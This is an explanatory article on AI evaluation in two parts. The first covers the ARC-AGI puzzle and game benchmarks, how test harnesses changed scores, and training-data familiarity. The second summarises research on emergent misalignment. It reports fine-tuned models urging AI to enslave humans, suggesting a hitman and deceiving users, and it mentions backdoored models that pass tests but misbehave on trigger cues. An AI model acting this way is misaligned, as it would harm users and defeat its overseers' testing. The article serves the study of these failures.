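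Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most real ones. Each black grid has three grey columns at the bottom. In the first example their heights, from left to right, are 5, 2 and 3 cells, and the first column turns red. In the second example the heights are 1, 3 and 2, and the second column turns red. In the test grid the heights are 6, 5 and 8.

After one example, the rule could be to colour the leftmost column red, any column of more than four cells, or the tallest column. The second example rules out the first two, because its red column is in the middle and has only three cells. The answer is therefore to colour the tallest column in the test grid, which is the third, even though no column in that position turned red in the examples. A language model usually has to work this out from rows of numbers that stand for colours, rather than from a picture.

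People find the real puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but often requires several rules in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 on the older ones. Each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people.

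### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, this means pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The first level is so easy that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

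The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to differ from the others, so they checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by those who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model isn't penalised for thinking longer before each one.

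This scale is stricter than the percentage of games solved. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Two tests, two steep climbs

In 2020 the best entry in the first public competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately did badly, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* the newest of them were still doing badly in March 2026. Reasoning models were the first to make real progress.

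On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recorded 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 and 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3 were almost zero at first but soon rose. The table gives ARC Prize's results under two test set-ups.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
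| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize gave the March figure after rescoring the launch results. The December figures are less certain because they come from a short news article by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, about results the foundation announced on 4 December.

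### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, a separate program that sends it each grid, passes its chosen action to the game and controls how much of the game's history the model can see.

In July OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly and found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, keeping only a record of the moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit. In a long game, the model no longer had access to the record of how it had solved the early levels.

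OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. With these two changes and the same weights, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

This experiment also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring reasoning mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The mistakes may well have been real, but a model that forgets its plan after every move will also seem to reason badly, and the two are hard to tell apart from transcripts. OpenAI's experiment is better evidence than the transcripts because it changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

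ARC Prize now reports scores from both set-ups. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, using the features that its developer built for this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
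|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous figures come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" did far better in the Provider Adapter harness than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard one. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of thinking per move. This may also explain why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness, since that harness discards private reasoning and a model set to "none" has none to lose.

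Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the progress because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on the same harness, 62.7%, which is still a very large rise in about two months.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. The Standard harness tests all models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should succeed in it. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the models and, according to ARC Prize, gives no hints about the games. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra's weights can do the task at all.

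Besides preserving memory, a custom harness can have a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested models with such a harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness.

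That result warrants more caution than Astra's. ARC Prize has not verified it, and Zeng and colleagues reran, at a higher setting, any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Anyone can play the 25 public games, so designers can also adjust a harness to suit those games. A competitor whose entry ARC Prize describes found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on hidden ones.

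### Training until the puzzles are familiar

ARC Prize doubts that the high scores on its first two tests came entirely from better reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes another way a developer could raise scores. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this yields millions of puzzles. A hidden test puzzle may then be new in its details but resemble many that the model has practised.

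The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a line in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to the numbers 3 and 6, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

The model had evidently seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles and their colour code have been online for years. The quotation is therefore good evidence that the format appeared in training, but weak evidence of a programme to generate millions of similar puzzles. Some competitors openly train on generated puzzles. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest that way, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

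A better clue is how little the skill carried over to the next test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the harness, but even with its memory restored, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. If Sol had learned a general way of working out unfamiliar rules, we would expect more of that skill to transfer. The comparison isn't clean, though, because ARC-AGI-3 players must also explore and discover the goal, which the grid puzzles don't require.

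Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. ARC Prize scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' computers. It keeps a separate private set for its competition, where entries run without internet access, so those puzzles never reach an outside company. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore don't depend on having seen the answers.

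### Searching through possible rules

A sceptic could also say that the models find rules by trying a large number of them. This is possible because a model can test each rule against the example pairs and reject any that fails to reproduce them. In the invented puzzle, a model could try "leftmost", drop it when it fails on the second example, and move on to "tallest". ARC Prize (2025) calls these cycles of proposing and correcting "refinement loops" and describes them as the main advance of that year.

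Blind search quickly becomes impractical as the sequences of operations get longer. If a program has 100 basic operations, such as "recolour" and "rotate", there are 10,000 sequences of two operations but a trillion of six. That may be why the winning program of 2020 solved only about 20% of the puzzles. A successful search has to try the likeliest rules first, and a model can learn which those are only from its training. Search and training on similar puzzles are therefore partly the same explanation, since the training guides the search.

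Cost roughly indicates how much searching a system does. The winning entry of 2025, which scored 24%, cost about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, so by then that score did not require enormous computation. In the games, Astra's best result cost $18,817 by ARC Prize's figures, while its runs in the Standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791, so spending more did not mean a higher score.

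Astra still costs more than a person. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it. The lowest comparable cost for an AI comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where an unverified entry called Tycho completed the public games with a score of 100% for $2,986, or about $119 per game.

The number of actions Astra took is harder to explain by brute force. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people to solve the games. So Astra wasn't trying actions at random until something worked. It could still have searched in its reasoning, which the score doesn't count, but that would have required a fairly accurate idea of what each action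 would do.

### Astra's notes

Astra's notes give the best available view of how it plays. One note from the game wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. In another game, Astra wrote ordered lists of mechanisms to extend or retract. When ARC Prize let it write programs, it built a maze solver for tu93, then separate programs for combat and for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened next.

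Notes like these resemble a world model, and there is more reason to trust them than Claude's account of its addition, because in the Standard harness they are Astra's only deliberate memory and so have to contain something useful. But a note about the player's position doesn't explain how the network inferred the rules of the game. ARC Prize cannot trace that inside the model because OpenAI has not released the weights. In the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra plays best, ARC Prize cannot even read the preserved reasoning.

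### A perfect score is not general intelligence

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to around the time of this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games cover a small part of that. Unlike running a shop or raising a child, each game has a fixed goal and is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

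Results on the older tests are another reason for caution. In 2025 a network with only about 7 million parameters solved around 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many parameters. Nobody would call such a small network generally intelligent, so a respectable score on these puzzles can't require general intelligence. A score of 99.9% on the games is much harder to get, but it doesn't prove general intelligence either. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, about inventing new ideas.

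The progress is still real. Astra learned to play hidden games from very few moves, and the simplest explanation is that it has become much better at working out rules within this broad type of game. ARC scores can't show how far that ability extends to other types of problems.

### Why nobody can prove that a test is unfamiliar

Judging whether a test is out-of-distribution requires knowing the model's training data, which leading developers keep secret. ARC Prize can therefore guarantee that it has not published a game, but not that Astra had never practised on a similar one. Between March and September 2026, any developer could study the 25 public games and commission thousands more like them. It is not known whether OpenAI did so.

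The first scores on a new test are the most informative because developers have had no time to prepare for it. The 0.5% score from March 2026 would therefore be better evidence of performance on unfamiliar problems than any later score, except that the harness limited the models' performance. Some of the later rise came from better memory, some from better models and perhaps some from practice, but nobody can tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

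Even with complete access to the training data, it would be difficult to judge whether a puzzle is new to a model. Suppose the model had practised a puzzle in which the largest shape turns red. A puzzle in which the tallest column turns red might have almost no cells in common with it, so an automatic search for duplicates would miss the match, even though a person would see nearly the same puzzle. ARC Prize's comparison of program lengths is a sensible way to measure such similarity, but it needs a written solution for both tasks, and a developer's collection may contain millions of tasks.

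Researchers who train their own networks can avoid this problem by choosing what to leave out of the training data, as Li's team did with one of Othello's opening moves. Doing the same for Astra would mean removing every puzzle and game that involves, say, moving patrols, retraining the model from scratch and testing whether it could still complete tu93. Only OpenAI could run that experiment, and it would have to pay to train Astra a second time.

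## Insecure code: narrow training that changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one task can teach it much more than anyone intended. In early 2025, researchers reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as deceiving users or encouraging them to harm themselves. The researchers chose "emergent" because their field already used the word for unexpected behaviours that appear only in sufficiently large or capable models.

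### From flawed code to hostile answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with insecure code, without a warning to the user. One reply copied a file as requested, then gave everyone with access to the computer permission to change it. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected.

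When the researchers asked the model about other things, its answers unexpectedly included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. One published answer suggests hiring a hitman to a user who has had enough of their husband.

The researchers had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers for harm. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini showed little of the effect. Among the open models in the original study, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

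### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained other models in nearly the same way to find out what caused the change. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so neither fine-tuning in general nor training on code was enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests also did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the effect was not just a loss of refusals.

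The most informative control used the same flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Training on this version did not produce the effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the code implies.

A simple calculation shows why the request could matter. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious, and 90% of their replies contain a hidden flaw, compared with 10% of honest programmers' replies. After three flawed replies, the chance that the programmer is malicious is 88%. But if the user asked for the flaws, honest programmers would supply them as often as malicious ones, and the chance would stay at 1%. Training a network may have a similar result, though it doesn't perform this exact calculation.

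Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained, so safety training is not the cause. However, the model answered everything in code, which made it hard to tell ordinary flaws from broader misalignment.

The evidence about intent has become less certain. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. These rates may be too low to reveal a difference. Nadaf also measured how far the first training step moved the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code moved it slightly further than the teaching version did, but ordinary chat moved it furthest of the three.

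### Features for toxic and sarcastic characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training data other than code could also produce the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

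They then used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and compared how active each one was before and after fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and tested each by adding its direction to the original model's activations. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine fire on sarcasm.

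Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. This feature also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

Wang and colleagues propose that these features form in pretraining. A model can better predict what a villain in a story will say next if it represents the speaker as a villain. Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen the same features because they make bad advice more likely. The features also affect the model's answers on every other subject, so those answers change too.

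Changing the features changed the behaviour in both directions, which is good evidence that they help cause it. The explanation is incomplete, however, because no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and empathetic language became less active. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment.

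Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran the same reply through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations came from the description. In each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions. The sets of directions overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

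When Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment can't show that they are responsible only for the *spread* of the behaviour. The experiment also covered only one model.

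### Why a general change may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful advice in general, or only on medical questions. Both behaviours fit the training examples equally well, because every example is medical. The narrower behaviour also requires the model to distinguish medical questions from others, and nothing in the training data rewards it for doing so.

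Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this idea in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, the model learned to give bad advice only in the intended field. The narrow solution is therefore possible, but the general solution had a lower loss on the training examples and was less sensitive to small disturbances. This helps explain why ordinary training arrives at the general solution, although not how large the effect will be.

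OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information than a full written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the model's chains of thought mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

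Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as strongly along the persona directions as along random ones. The general change may be easier to learn, but not because the loss is almost flat along these directions, which would let training move the model along them with little increase in loss.

### Whether the models share one direction

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models trained on different kinds of harmful advice became misaligned in nearly the same way internally. They calculated a "misalignment direction" for each model from differences in its average activations. The cosine similarity between these directions was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Subtracting the direction reduced misalignment.

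In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement depends on the training data. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

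The earlier datasets were all advice, which probably explains much of their agreement. Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They could predict which prompts would bring out the most harmful answers. For 822 prompts from real users, they measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning data. The closer the prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This fits an observation by Betley's team, whose insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code.

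The distances can be calculated before fine-tuning, so this is a step towards prediction. But −0.73 overstates how well the method would do on a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that worked best. The method ranks questions for a given dataset but doesn't predict how misaligned the model will be overall.

Li and colleagues argue that the pattern contradicts the persona explanation, because instructing a model to be evil did not consistently produce it. In Olmo, though, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning. The results are good evidence against an evil persona that affects every answer equally, but they do not rule out persona features that are more active on some questions than on others.

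### Traits that pass through numbers

Fine-tuning on lists of numbers can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned another copy on the sequences. That copy became misaligned, most clearly when questions had the same format as the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, so the data still showed some sign of the misalignment.

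In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes number sequences that never mention it. A "student" model trained on those numbers can acquire the trait. Students named owls as their favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

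Models can pass on misalignment in the same way. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1.

That condition suggests that the numbers don't contain an ordinary code for "owl", because a different model could learn such a code too. More likely, whatever makes the teacher favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Imitating those numbers may strengthen the same internal connections in a student with the same starting weights, but a different model has different connections. This is still a guess. Cloud told IBM in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, "We don't know exactly how it works".

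*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, training all the weights should largely prevent the effect. Outsiders can't easily check this for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

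### Replications and failures in 2026

The most systematic comparison covered eight open models and 13 training sets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested each fine-tuned model for eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They scored each behaviour by the formula

shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

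If a model deceived in 60% of answers before fine-tuning and 80% after, the shift would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The table gives the average shift over all behaviours and training sets, and the change in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
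| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size is a poor predictor of the shift here, though earlier work by Turner and colleagues found that misalignment increased with size in most model families. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Qwen3.8 may have scored almost zero because its unusual design let LoRA modify the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

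Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original cause, gave these models an average score of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions. It did change their behaviour, with a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, but a researcher who asked only the original questions would have missed this. Fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions often differed in which behaviours had changed.

### Attempts to prevent or undo it

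Stopping the training early doesn't seem to prevent the misalignment. In Qwen2.5-Coder, misalignment and the ability to write insecure code developed together, so there was no clear point at which the model had learned only the intended task.

Cleaner data helps, but the share of bad data that causes misalignment depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure, but 25% bad data was enough for health advice. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Monitoring it could therefore warn developers early, though only once fine-tuning had begun.

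A misaligned model can also appear easy to repair. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned answers by training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code. Training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the advice came from a different field.

But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that such repairs can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist further training on risky advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, though. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. Length may not explain Wang's result with secure code, since secure and insecure versions of a program are probably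 similar in length.

Other methods act on the model's internals during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes blocking selected sparse autoencoder features during fine-tuning. Such methods may also block useful learning. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona directions prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the intended task. Nadaf also tried editing the weights after training, but this did not remove the misalignment.

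A model that passes a test after repair may still be misaligned in other circumstances. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński's team in which, after some countermeasures, models behaved well in standard tests but became misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues. Betley's team had already trained such a model deliberately, using a trigger word.

### Predicting which data will have broad effects

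Betley and colleagues report that the original result surprised even researchers in the field. Later work has made the direction of the change less surprising, but nobody can yet reliably predict from a dataset and a model how much the model's general behaviour will change. After training on insecure code, a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were misaligned, compared with about half of GPT-4.1's and almost none of those from Domingues's open models.

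Woodruff (2025) found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, could cause emergent misalignment, so searching the training data for obviously harmful examples wouldn't be enough to rule it out. But when Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people instead of by a model, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

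Researchers could run a useful test by choosing several new datasets and models, then publishing, before training, their predictions of the overall misalignment rate and of which behaviours will change. They should include harmless-looking data and train each combination of model and dataset several times. Li's distance measure could predict which questions would be most affected, but researchers would need another method to predict the size of the effect.
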